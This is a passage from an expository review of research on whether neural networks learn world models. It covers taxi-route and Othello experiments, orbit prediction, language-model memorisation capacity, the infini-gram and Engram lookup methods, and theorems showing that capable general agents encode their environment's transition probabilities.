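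The researchers also drew the map implied by 6,400 of the third network's routes. They used real streets where possible and added a nonexistent one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. To check whether a few random errors could explain this, they took correct routes and changed turns at the network's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one.

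### Forced detours

Detours give the clearest evidence, because a network forced off its planned route needs the map to reach its destination. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, and a path to the destination always remained.

When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of turns, the share of the first network's routes that were valid fell from 99 to 69 per cent. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, and only about a third of routes that long would contain a replaced turn, so a single replacement must usually have been enough to make the network fail. With 10 per cent of turns replaced, only 8 per cent of its routes were valid. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 74 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns.

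Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast between the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 98 to 100 per cent on every compression and distinction measure, and it completed at least 96 per cent of games legally however often the researchers replaced its moves. The version trained on expert games scored zero for compression. With 10 per cent of its moves replaced, it completed only 5 per cent of games legally.

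Random games and random walks contain many situations that skilled players and drivers avoid, so a network trained on them has to learn what happens in those situations too. The random datasets were also much larger, but size is unlikely to be the main reason. The traffic dataset had more than ten times as many routes as the plain shortest-route dataset and did not produce a clearly better map.

The network's design and training goal also matter. In their own taxi experiments, Teoh and colleagues used 48 layers instead of 12, with a similar number of weights. They report that the extra depth helped substantially, while widening each layer did very little. This is plausible because tracking a position through many turns takes many computing steps. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several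 turns at once improved compression but slightly reduced distinction precision. A network that merges equivalent histories more readily can also merge some that differ.

### Planets without gravity

A correct world model should help with questions other than the one used in training. Johannes Kepler could predict planetary orbits by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and could answer other questions, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

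They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions, even for new solar systems. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, giving it the right answer for only 1 per cent of the points. A network that already represented masses and distances in a usable form should be able to predict the force at the remaining points, but this one predicted it poorly.

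To see what the network had learned instead, the researchers trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. According to Newton, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same method recovered Newton's law every time.

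The researchers tried a similar test on Othello. They randomly labelled each board 0 or 1, trained a network on a few labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different games that led to the same board. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves scored 0.70, the same as one that hadn't. The transformer that had learned to predict moves was worse at giving different answers for different boards, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84.

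This seems to happen because the networks tend to group boards that have the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained another type of network, Mamba, to report the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This grouping is coarser than causal states, which also separate histories whose legal moves differ only later in the game.

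These results are consistent with the successful edits to Othello-GPT's board. Those edits show that a network uses the board for the task it was trained on. A network can do this and still fail the newer test, which measures whether it relies on the board when a few examples of an unfamiliar task leave many other explanations open.

### A choice between Kepler and Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure with gravity to how the network received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval an arbitrary symbol. The network had to learn which intervals were close together, and it did so only roughly. In its internal representation, points on a circle became four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on distance, so the network had little chance of finding the law without accurate distances.

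Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numerical coordinates instead. At first, small errors built up until planets fell into the sun or flew away, but adding random noise to the training data solved this. Networks given 100 past positions still didn't learn Newton's law. Linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. When a network was given only the last two positions, probes recovered the force better than the shape, accounting for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the force.

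Two positions are enough because, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of gravity. In this experiment the sun's pull depended only on the planet's position, so a network that predicts well from two positions has to calculate something close to the force. The result is therefore partly built into the task, much as accurate prediction of Mess3 required information about its belief states. The researchers also used simpler solar systems than the original study, and their probes don't show whether the network would apply the law to a new task.

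The networks given 100 positions made better long-range predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points reduces the effect of noise. Training that rewards only prediction would therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's. An ellipse is still a generative model, since a few numbers are enough to calculate the whole orbit, including parts the network wasn't given, but it doesn't describe the force.

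### When to credit a network with a world model

Some of these disagreements arise because researchers mean different things by "world model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that depends on a network's internal activity. They point out that a table of move sequences could predict every position in noughts and crosses, but that it would be unhelpful to call this a model of the game. They look for a simplified description of the world, such as the board, that a simple function can recover from the network. They then add three conditions to exclude trivial cases:

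- The model is learned if an equally simple function cannot recover it from the input.
- It is emergent if an equally simple function cannot recover it from the output.
- It is causal if changing it inside the network changes the output in the way the model predicts.

Othello-GPT does well by these standards. A linear probe recovers the board from the trained network but does much worse on an untrained one, so the probe isn't just reading the board from the list of moves. The board can't be read from the output either, because different boards can allow the same moves. The interventions show that the board representation affects the network's predictions. But the representation isn't what the proposal calls causally complete, since the network also uses shortcuts late in the game. Probes can also recover the board from the one-layer networks, but those networks fail the causal condition.

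The taxi networks are harder to classify. Probes recover the current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for an untrained network, but nobody edited the represented location to see whether the next turn changed. A successful edit would show only that the network represents where the taxi is, not which streets lead from there. The incoherent map and failed detours concern the streets. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions to later work, so a network could meet their conditions without being able to predict where a turn leads.

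Whether the networks trained on orbits learned a world model depends on which model one looks for. The networks given 100 positions represent ellipses well, but without an intervention we can't tell whether they meet the causal condition. The network in the original study shows no sign of Newton's law.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that researchers have not agreed on what a world model is. Its own definition requires a compressed model of how the physical world changes from one state to the next, so a record of the present state would not be enough.

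### Partial models

A defender of the taxi networks could reply that an inaccurate world model is still a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for "local" world models, which work only for some inputs, and suspect that these are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems. If a network meets their conditions only approximately, they take this as evidence that a world model explains part of its behaviour, perhaps alongside fragile heuristics. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also says Othello-GPT has an internal model of the game's rules and board.

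This reply is right that one failed test doesn't turn a network into a lookup table. The taxi networks found routes between pairs of places that were absent from their training, which a list of stored routes could not do. But calling a world model partial is informative only if we can say where it works. The world model in Othello-GPT trained on random games works for nearly every legal position, and even for some impossible ones. The one in the network trained on shortest taxi routes works in a much narrower range of situations, and it usually fails after one wrong turn.

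## Language models: what they store and what they compute

A language model receives a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for each possible next token. To do this by lookup alone, it would need a row for every sequence it might receive. With 50,000 different tokens and sequences of 1,000 tokens, that is 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, rows. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but leaving them out would still leave too many rows. At five bits per word, there are about 10¹¹⁰⁰ sensible passages of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words).

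Training text can fill only a tiny part of such a table. DeepSeek trained one of its latest models on 45 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026), which could fill at most 45 trillion rows. Almost every long passage a user types is new. These numbers, like Shieber's storage limit, rule out a complete table such as Block's machine, but a language model could still store a great deal.

### How much a network can memorise

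A model that correctly completes a sentence from its training text may have stored the sentence, or it may have worked out the ending. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by treating models as compressors. If a model gives a text probability p, a computer can use the model to encode that text in about log₂(1/p) bits. The researchers compare the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. The number of bits memorised is

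log₂(model's probability / reference model's probability),

or zero if the reference model does at least as well.

If the model needs 100 bits to encode a sentence and the reference model needs 160, the model has memorised 60 bits of it. If both need 100 bits, the model has memorised nothing specific to that sentence, even if it can recite every word. For example, a model may give all the digits of 2¹⁰⁰ because it can do the multiplication, and a reference model that can multiply would predict them too.

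For ordinary text, the reference model's training data included the other model's. The method therefore assumes that the reference model was trained on too much text to memorize individual passages.

Morris and colleagues measured the most a network can store by training small transformers on random sequences, which have no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The networks completely memorised small sets of sequences. With larger sets, the total amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a million weights can hold about 5,100 of these sequences.

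Each weight took up 16 bits, most of which did not serve as raw storage. Doubling this to 32 bits raised the average amount stored per weight only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. The figure also depends on the task and the network. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for another small transformer that had to memorise random labels.

If 3.6 bits per weight holds for larger models, one with 8 billion weights can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens. It would have one bit of storage for about every 520 tokens, far too little to keep most of the text even in compressed form. Much of what the model learns must therefore apply to many passages. The 520 figure is an average, so the model could still store a famous passage that appears thousands of times.

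The researchers repeated the experiment on ordinary web text with duplicates removed. Predictions on unseen text got worse as the training set approached the network's capacity, then improved rapidly once the set exceeded it. This may be because a network with no room to store examples separately has to use what they have in common. The result resembles the critical dataset size in Varma and colleagues' theory of grokking, although in that theory the change happens because memorising becomes inefficient, not because space runs out.

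With the largest training sets, the networks completed passages from their training text about as often as passages they had never seen. Morris and colleagues conclude that all the successful completions with training sets of that size came from generalisation.

### A predictor that only looks things up

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) shows how far lookup can get without a neural network. It describes infini-gram, a program built from 5 trillion tokens of text that predicts the next token by the old method of counting n-grams, which are runs of n tokens. Earlier programs of this kind usually stopped at five tokens because the tables grow very quickly with n. Even a five-token table for 1.4 trillion tokens of text would take up 28 TB.

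Infini-gram stores the text itself instead of a table of counts, along with a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the text "aabaca", the sorted endings are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". All the endings that begin with "a" are next to each other, so the program can count the four occurrences of "a" by finding the first and last. The same method works for a phrase of any length and takes about 20 milliseconds on 1.4 trillion tokens.

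To predict the next token, the program works as follows:

1. It finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the prompt that also occurs somewhere in its stored text.
2. It collects the tokens that follow that run each time it occurs.
3. It gives each of these tokens a probability equal to its share of the occurrences.

The researchers tested the method on human-written documents, using 360 billion tokens of stored text from which they had removed documents that overlapped with the test. They counted a prediction as right if the program gave the actual next token a probability above one half. The program was right 47 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for a five-token version. When at least 15 tokens matched, it was right more than 75 per cent of the time.

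Infini-gram is good at finishing long words, common phrases and names, such as "Trinity College" after "Tr". It is worse at recalling facts, such as which name should come next. Liu and colleagues think it has too little context for this. The match also has to be exact, so changing one recent word can prevent it from using anything before that word, even if the meaning is the same.

Adding infini-gram's predictions improved even Llama-2 70B, a neural language model with 70 billion weights. It reduced the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, from 4.65 to 4.20. But in early experiments with generating text, infini-gram sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, which led the combined model off topic. A fixed mixture of the two cannot detect when a stored continuation doesn't suit the passage.

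### Engram: a table inside the network

In January 2026, Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University put a table called Engram inside a transformer and let the network control how much of it to use. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, they argue that ordinary transformers waste their early layers rebuilding what is in effect a fixed table, because these models have no direct way to look things up.

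Their example is the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", which an earlier study traced through the layers of a language model. In the first three layers, the model's activity at "Wales" represented a country. In layers 4 and 5 it represented the title Princess of Wales, and only in layer 6 did it represent Diana herself. The phrase always refers to the same person, so a table could supply this information in one step. But the example doesn't show that the early layers were doing nothing else useful.

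Engram works in four steps:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, accents or a leading space. This shrinks the vocabulary by 23 per cent.
2. At each position, it takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens.
3. It applies a hash function, a fixed formula that turns each of these short phrases into a row number, and fetches the vector (list of numbers) stored in that row. It does this eight times for each phrase, with different formulas and tables.
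4. It multiplies the combined vectors by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the network's internal activity.

Hashing is necessary because there are too many possible phrases to give each its own row. In DeepSeek's later model, V4.1-Flash, 99,092 tokens remain after merging, and these can form about 9.8 billion pairs. Each table has about 16 million rows, so around 600 pairs share each row. Two phrases that share a row in one table will almost always have different rows in the other seven, so the eight rows together still distinguish them.

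The gate depends on everything the network has worked out so far, not just the last few tokens. It is calculated as

gate = σ(h · k / √d),

where h is the network's present state, k comes from the fetched vectors, d is the length of h and k, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A value of 3 inside the brackets gives a gate of 0.95, and −3 gives 0.05. If the fetched information doesn't suit the passage, the network can almost ignore it.

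Training adjusts the stored vectors along with the rest of the network, so nobody has to write them. Later layers can combine these vectors with other information, whereas a table that directly produces the next token stores finished answers.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A table adds weights to a model, and a larger model usually performs better anyway, so Cheng and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed. They started with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, or "experts", and uses only a few of them for each token. They then removed some experts and used the same number of weights for the Engram table, without changing the amount of computation per token.

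In a model with 9.9 billion weights, of which 993 million were active for each token, prediction error was 1.7248 when all the idle weights belonged to experts. It fell to 1.7109 with about 20 per cent of those weights in the table, so the model gave the correct next token about 1.4 per cent more probability on average. With about 60 per cent in the table, the model did only as well as it had with no table, and with more it did worse. A smaller model had nearly the same best split, with 20 to 25 per cent in the table.

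*Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), published the same month, independently found that making the table too large harms the model. It recommends using no more than half of a model's weights for stored n-grams.

The researchers then compared two models with 26.7 billion weights, both trained on 262 billion tokens. One had 72 selectable experts in each layer. The other had 55, plus a table of 5.7 billion weights.

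| Test | Experts only (%) | Experts and table (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts, many about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
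| Finding several items in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

The last row comes from further training on long texts. Some of the other gains are small, such as the 3 points on HumanEval, which amount to about five more problems solved out of 164. But the model with the table did better on all the standard tests in the comparison.

Surprisingly, reasoning improved more than recall of facts. The researchers attribute this to the table freeing the early layers for other work. To test this, they tried to read a prediction from each layer, and found that the model with the table came close to its final prediction in an earlier layer. They also compared the two models' internal activity at the ends of names, and found that layer 5 of the model with the table most closely resembled roughly layer 12 of the other model.

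This evidence supports the claim that the table saves work on names, but it supports the claim about reasoning less directly. It doesn't show that the later layers use the time they gain to solve reasoning problems. The proposed explanation for the improvement on long texts is similarly that the table handles nearby words and leaves attention free for distant ones.

The table's position in the network also matters. In a smaller 12-layer model, a single table worked best in layer 2. In layer 1, the network has not yet used attention to gather the context that the gate needs. By later layers, it has already done much of the computation the table could have replaced.

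### What happens without the table

When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in their trained model, it kept 29 per cent of its score on TriviaQA but 93 per cent on C3, a Chinese reading test in which the answer depends on the passage provided.

The switch-off test shows where the model with a table stored its facts during training. It does not show that a model needs a table to know facts, because the model without one scored almost as well on TriviaQA as the intact model.

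A large drop in performance when a table is removed does not always mean that the table retrieves specific content. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) tested an Engram module in a model that generates images. Removing the module's contribution made the images much worse, raising a standard measure of image error from 4.89 to 115. But replacing the stored content with material from images of the right class worked no better than using material from the wrong class. The paper concludes that the module supplied general statistics about small parts of images, not information about particular subjects.

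The evidence for retrieval is stronger in language. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's tables to zero, and its PopQA score fell from 52.4 to 15.6. The answers were still well formed but factually wrong. In another experiment, the team compressed the tables to about one bit per number. The original model correctly gave Anthony Burgess as the author of *The Pianoplayers*, but the version with compressed tables gave Ellen Gilchrist.

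### Adoption and the question of frequency

Two major Chinese developers adopted the idea within the year. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, has 196 billion weights in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the language model, so the tables hold 26 per cent of the total. It looks up phrases of two, three and four tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, described in August in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), has 51 billion weights in its tables (29 per cent) and 125 billion elsewhere.

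Both shares are slightly above the best split in the original experiment, which measured prediction error. The Qwen team found that this measure can be misleading. As they enlarged the table, prediction error kept falling, but accuracy on practical tests stopped improving. With a fixed number of weights, the split with the lowest error did not have the highest accuracy.

Tables also add little running time because the row numbers depend only on the tokens, so a computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the earlier layers are still working. It cannot do this for experts, because the choice of experts depends on the results of those layers. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL*, put the amount fetched at about 5 KB per token for each layer with a table. When Cheng and colleagues added a table of 100 billion weights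 to smaller models and fetched its rows from ordinary memory, the models slowed by at most 2.8 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues describe the table as suiting fixed, local patterns. In their model, the gate opened most at the ends of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "By the way". Such phrases mean nearly the same thing wherever they appear, and two or three tokens are enough to identify them. The table-like features that handle final digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku have the same advantages, because there are few possible keys and each always has the same answer.

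A pattern has to occur often enough for training to produce a useful entry, but Chen and colleagues found that the table helped little with the most common patterns in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They counted how often each row came up in a sample of 115 million tokens. In one set of tables, rows that came up more than 1,000 times accounted for 32 per cent of lookups on PopQA but only 3.8 per cent of the lookups' estimated effect on the network. Rows that never came up in the sample accounted for 14 per cent of lookups and 23 per cent of the effect.

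In the question about *The Pianoplayers*, the gate was 0.035 at the word "The", but between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The network can process "the" without help, but it may have no other information about an obscure novel. Engram can also help with facts that infini-gram does poorly on, because infini-gram has to find the author's name by matching the words just before it, while Engram only has to recognise the title and the network can then use the stored information to answer the question.

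The same entry can be useful in one sentence and useless in another. For the phrase "a good", the squared gate values were 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". A table keyed to two or three tokens cannot distinguish these sentences, so the network has to supply the rest of the context.

Storing facts in a table can also make them easier to change. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes a method that leaves the trained tables unchanged and adds a correction for each chosen phrase. The model applies the correction whenever exactly those tokens appear. A question that refers to the same person or thing in different words would not trigger the correction unless those words had their own.

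## Agents that can pursue many goals: a proof that they encode a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about every agent that can pursue a wide enough range of goals. Anyone who can query such an agent can work out the transition probabilities of its environment from its choices, with an error that shrinks as the agent becomes more capable. This holds regardless of how the agent works inside or how it learned, whereas experiments on trained networks show what those particular networks have stored or computed, and other networks may differ.

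The result is partly a reply to Brooks, who argued that a robot could use the world itself as its model. Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent trained to handle long and varied tasks must learn a world model.

### What the agent must be able to do

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The vacuum cleaner's world doesn't meet this last condition, because clean squares stay clean and the robot can never return to a state in which they were dirty. It would meet the condition if dirt sometimes reappeared.

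A goal specifies states or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be chained in a fixed order, and the agent can also be given a choice between several chains. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, through a series of actions that each have the right result, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. Depth does not limit how long a goal takes, since the agent can use any number of moves to reach an "eventually" sub-goal.

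The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and always makes the same choice when both are the same. If its failure rate is δ, its chance of success on every goal of depth n or less must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. For example, if the best possible robot would get the machine repaired or reported 60 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must do so at least 30 per cent of the time.

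For any such agent with n greater than 1, the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Take P = 0.3 and n = 101. For a perfect agent, the fraction is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 100 = 0.0042, so the error is at most 0.065. For an agent with δ = 0.5, it is at most 0.092. The limit falls to 0.05 if a perfect agent handles goals of depth 169, or if an agent with δ = 0.9 handles goals of depth 1,681. An agent that usually fails can therefore still need to encode an accurate model, provided its failure rate stays the same on very deep goals.

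Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, the limit for a perfect agent at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than P. Such an agent can treat the event as impossible and still meet the requirement.

### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof is a method for questioning the agent. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a block with probability 0.3, and an examiner wants to find this number from the robot's behaviour. The examiner gives the robot a goal with two options:

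- turn left, then try to pick up the block 50 times and succeed at most k times
- turn right, then try to pick up the block 50 times and succeed more than k times

The robot can't influence how many attempts succeed, so only its first move matters. That move shows which option it treats as more likely. The examiner then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with k = 0. A good agent turns right, since it will almost certainly succeed more than 0 times.
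2. Raise k by one and ask again, from the same starting point.
3. Stop when the robot first turns left, and divide that value of k by 50.

The chance of at most 14 successes is 0.447 and of at most 15 is 0.569, so a perfect agent switches at k = 15, and 15/50 = 0.3. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for making the attempt and one for its result, so 50 attempts plus the first move make a goal of depth 101.

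An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. If δ is 0.5, it can choose the less likely option as long as that option is at least half as likely as the other. With these numbers it can switch only at 14, 15 or 16, so the estimate will be between 0.28 and 0.32. The theorem's limit of 0.092 is much looser because it comes from an inequality that must hold for every P, n and δ.

The robot has to commit before its first attempt, so it can't test the gripper first. The theorem therefore applies to agents that already have the relevant knowledge when they receive the goal. An agent that has to learn about its gripper while pursuing the goal would often make the wrong first move.

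### Goals that end after one step

When n is 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues show that this isn't just a weakness of their method. They prove that when every goal must be achieved immediately after the agent's first action, even a perfect agent need not reveal anything about the size of any single transition probability.

Suppose gripping a block works 30 per cent of the time and scooping it up works 20 per cent of the time. An agent that wants the block at the next step should grip, and the same is true if the chances are 90 and 10 per cent, or 2 and 1 per cent. To handle one-step goals, an agent needs only a table of the best action for each state and each set of desired results, and this table doesn't contain the probabilities. The proof uses an extreme case in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good,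 so any pattern of choices is compatible with any value of P from 0 to 1.

Deeper goals reveal more because they let the examiner compare different numbers of successes of the same action. The agent then has to know how often gripping works, not only that it works more often than scooping.

### The good regulator theorem

A much older theorem is often cited for the same conclusion. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues argue that it shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpret that policy as a model, in which the action for each state represents the state.

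The weakness is that the policy may prescribe the same action in every state. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's only job is to make its location predictable, and its wheels never slip. If it moves left whatever it observes, it will always end up in square A. This policy regulates perfectly, but it doesn't distinguish between states and contains no information about dirt or the effect of moving right.

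Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, traces this problem to goals that need only immediate control. A constant policy can be enough for such goals, but not for tasks that require several coordinated steps. Goals like those for the gripper also rule out constant policies, because the right first move changes as k rises.

Richens and colleagues also distinguish their theorem from Leonard Savage's work of the 1950s on rational choice. Savage showed that an agent whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if it had a set of beliefs and maximised expected value. Those beliefs may be false, and it may even be possible to assign beliefs and desires to an agent that acts entirely at random. The newer theorem assumes that the agent actually succeeds, so the model it recovers has to be close to the truth. In a variant, the agent needs to do well only by the standards of its own model,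 and the same questions recover that model whether or not it is accurate.

### An experiment with 20 states and 5 actions

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler form of questioning on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour.

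The simpler method compares unbroken runs of successes and failures. With P = 0.3, the probability is 0.028 for ten failures in a row, 0.09 for two successes in a row, and 0.027 for three successes in a row. A perfect agent therefore chooses two successes over ten failures, but ten failures over three successes. The examiner takes 2.5, the midpoint of two and three, and solves P^2.5 = (1 − P)^10, which gives an estimate of 0.276. Longer runs give better estimates.

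| Steps of experience | Average error, depth 10 | Average error, depth 50 | Average error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Asking questions deeper than depth 50 helped very little, probably because questioning can't produce a better model than the agent has, and these agents had learned from limited experience.

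Every agent failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered models were still fairly accurate when the agents did well on average, which matters because real agents are also likely to fail completely on some goals.

All the agents in the experiment worked by learning a world model and planning with it, though the examiner saw only their choices. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether agents without a built-in world model acquire one.

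### A table that would meet the requirement

In the theorem, a world model is any approximation to the transition probabilities that is sufficiently accurate and determined by the policy. A lookup table can meet this definition, and the table needed for the proof is small.

A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. The gripper method uses 50 either-or goals for each probability, or 100,000 in all. An agent could store its first move for each goal as one bit. To reach the state where it makes the attempts, it would also need a second table with 400 entries, one for each pair of current state and destination. It then only has to repeat the action named in the goal, so the whole agent fits into about 13 kB.

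This agent never predicts the result of an action or compares two plans, but it performs optimally on every goal the examiner uses, so the examiner could recover the whole model from it. For the gripper, the table stores 15 right turns followed by 35 left turns as first moves, which amounts to writing the number 15 as a tally. The table contains the same information as a list of the 2,000 probabilities rounded to the nearest fiftieth, but in a less compact form. The list would take about 1.4 kB.

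Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their theorem proves that a world model exists in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". They make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Unlike probing a network's internal activity, their method works on agents whose insides nobody can examine, but it can't show where or how the agent holds the information. A network's activity must contain the model, since it produces the policy, but the encoding could be too complicated for any simple probe to read.

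The claim that there is no model-free path to general agents is therefore ambiguous. The theorem supports it if "model-free" means having no information about how the environment works. But the term usually means choosing actions from stored values or habits, and the theorem doesn't rule out a general agent that works this way. ACAS Xu's designers, for example, used a model to calculate a table, and the aircraft then acts from the table without using the model. The theorem does imply that any table with sufficiently general competence must contain the information in a model of its environment, so whoever or whatever filled in the table must have obtained that information somewhere.

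Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) argue in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that such tables are impractical, though this is a side point in a paper about the physics of agency. In their example, someone is deciding whether to walk or take the bus. A table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus reliability, timing and goals. It could handle unfamiliar cases only by interpolating between familiar ones, which works badly when circumstances interact in unexpected ways.

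The 13 kB table shows that this argument depends on the range of goals. The full theorem assumes the agent is competent at far more goals than the proof uses. The same small world has 100 state-action combinations, and a goal might require the agent to eventually reach any one of a chosen set of them. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, such sets. No computer could store a separate entry for each, but a planner with the 2,000 transition probabilities could work out what to do for any of these goals.

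Adlam and colleagues go further and conclude that an agent that can pursue so many goals must model its environment continuously as it acts. This doesn't follow, because full tables and continuous simulation are not the only options. Neither the compressed ACAS Xu network nor Chapman's block-stacking program stores a separate entry for every case or simulates what will happen next. The theorem doesn't establish whether a similar shortcut exists for a very wide range of goals, which depends on the regularities in the environment.

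### Changed environments and causes

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had proved a related theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). It concerns agents that keep performing well when their environment changes, rather than agents that pursue new goals in the same environment. An agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what.

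According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a garden robot checks each morning whether a sprinkler is on and whether the grass is wet. Half the time both are true, and half the time neither is. The robot can plan for any goal in this garden if it knows how its actions affect the chances of these two cases. It doesn't need to know whether the sprinkler wets the grass or wet grass switches on the sprinkler through a badly wired sensor.

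If somebody covers the lawn so that the grass stays dry, a sprinkler that causes the wetness will still run on half the mornings, but one that wet grass switches on will never run again. The transition probabilities from before the change are the same in both cases, so a robot that knows only those can't predict whether the sprinkler will run.

Transition probabilities contain some causal information, because they give the effects of the agent's own actions. But Nayebi shows that they don't generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. For example, if two switches each light a lamp half the time, they might always fail together, or one might work exactly when the other doesn't. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so they don't determine whether the second switch would have worked on an occasion when the first one failed.

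### Agents that choose at random

The original theorem covers only deterministic agents, but many trained systems choose actions partly at random. For any k, an agent that flips a coin for its first move in the gripper task succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, even if it has no information about the gripper.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, therefore requires a failure rate below one half and looks for the point where the agent's first move becomes more likely to be left than right. The guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents, because an agent that randomizes its choices can partly avoid learning which one is best. With P = 0.3, 50 attempts and δ = 0.25, the error is at most 0.13, compared with 0.075 in the original theorem.

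He also proves a result for the simpler goals that compare runs of successes with runs of failures. Each of these goals allows only two sequences, whereas a goal in the original proof, such as "at most 15 successes in 50", covers a huge number. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, the error still shrinks as the sequences get longer, at a rate of (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n rate in the original theorem's general bound.

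Nayebi allows random choices and replaces the requirement that the agent do well on every goal with a limit on its average failure rate. This is closer to the agents in the experiment, which failed completely on some goals. But his theorem then limits only the average error over all transitions. Part of that limit depends on the average failure rate and doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, so an agent that fails often need not encode an arbitrarily accurate model.

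### When the agent can't see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can't see the full state. The answer depends on how one states the goals.

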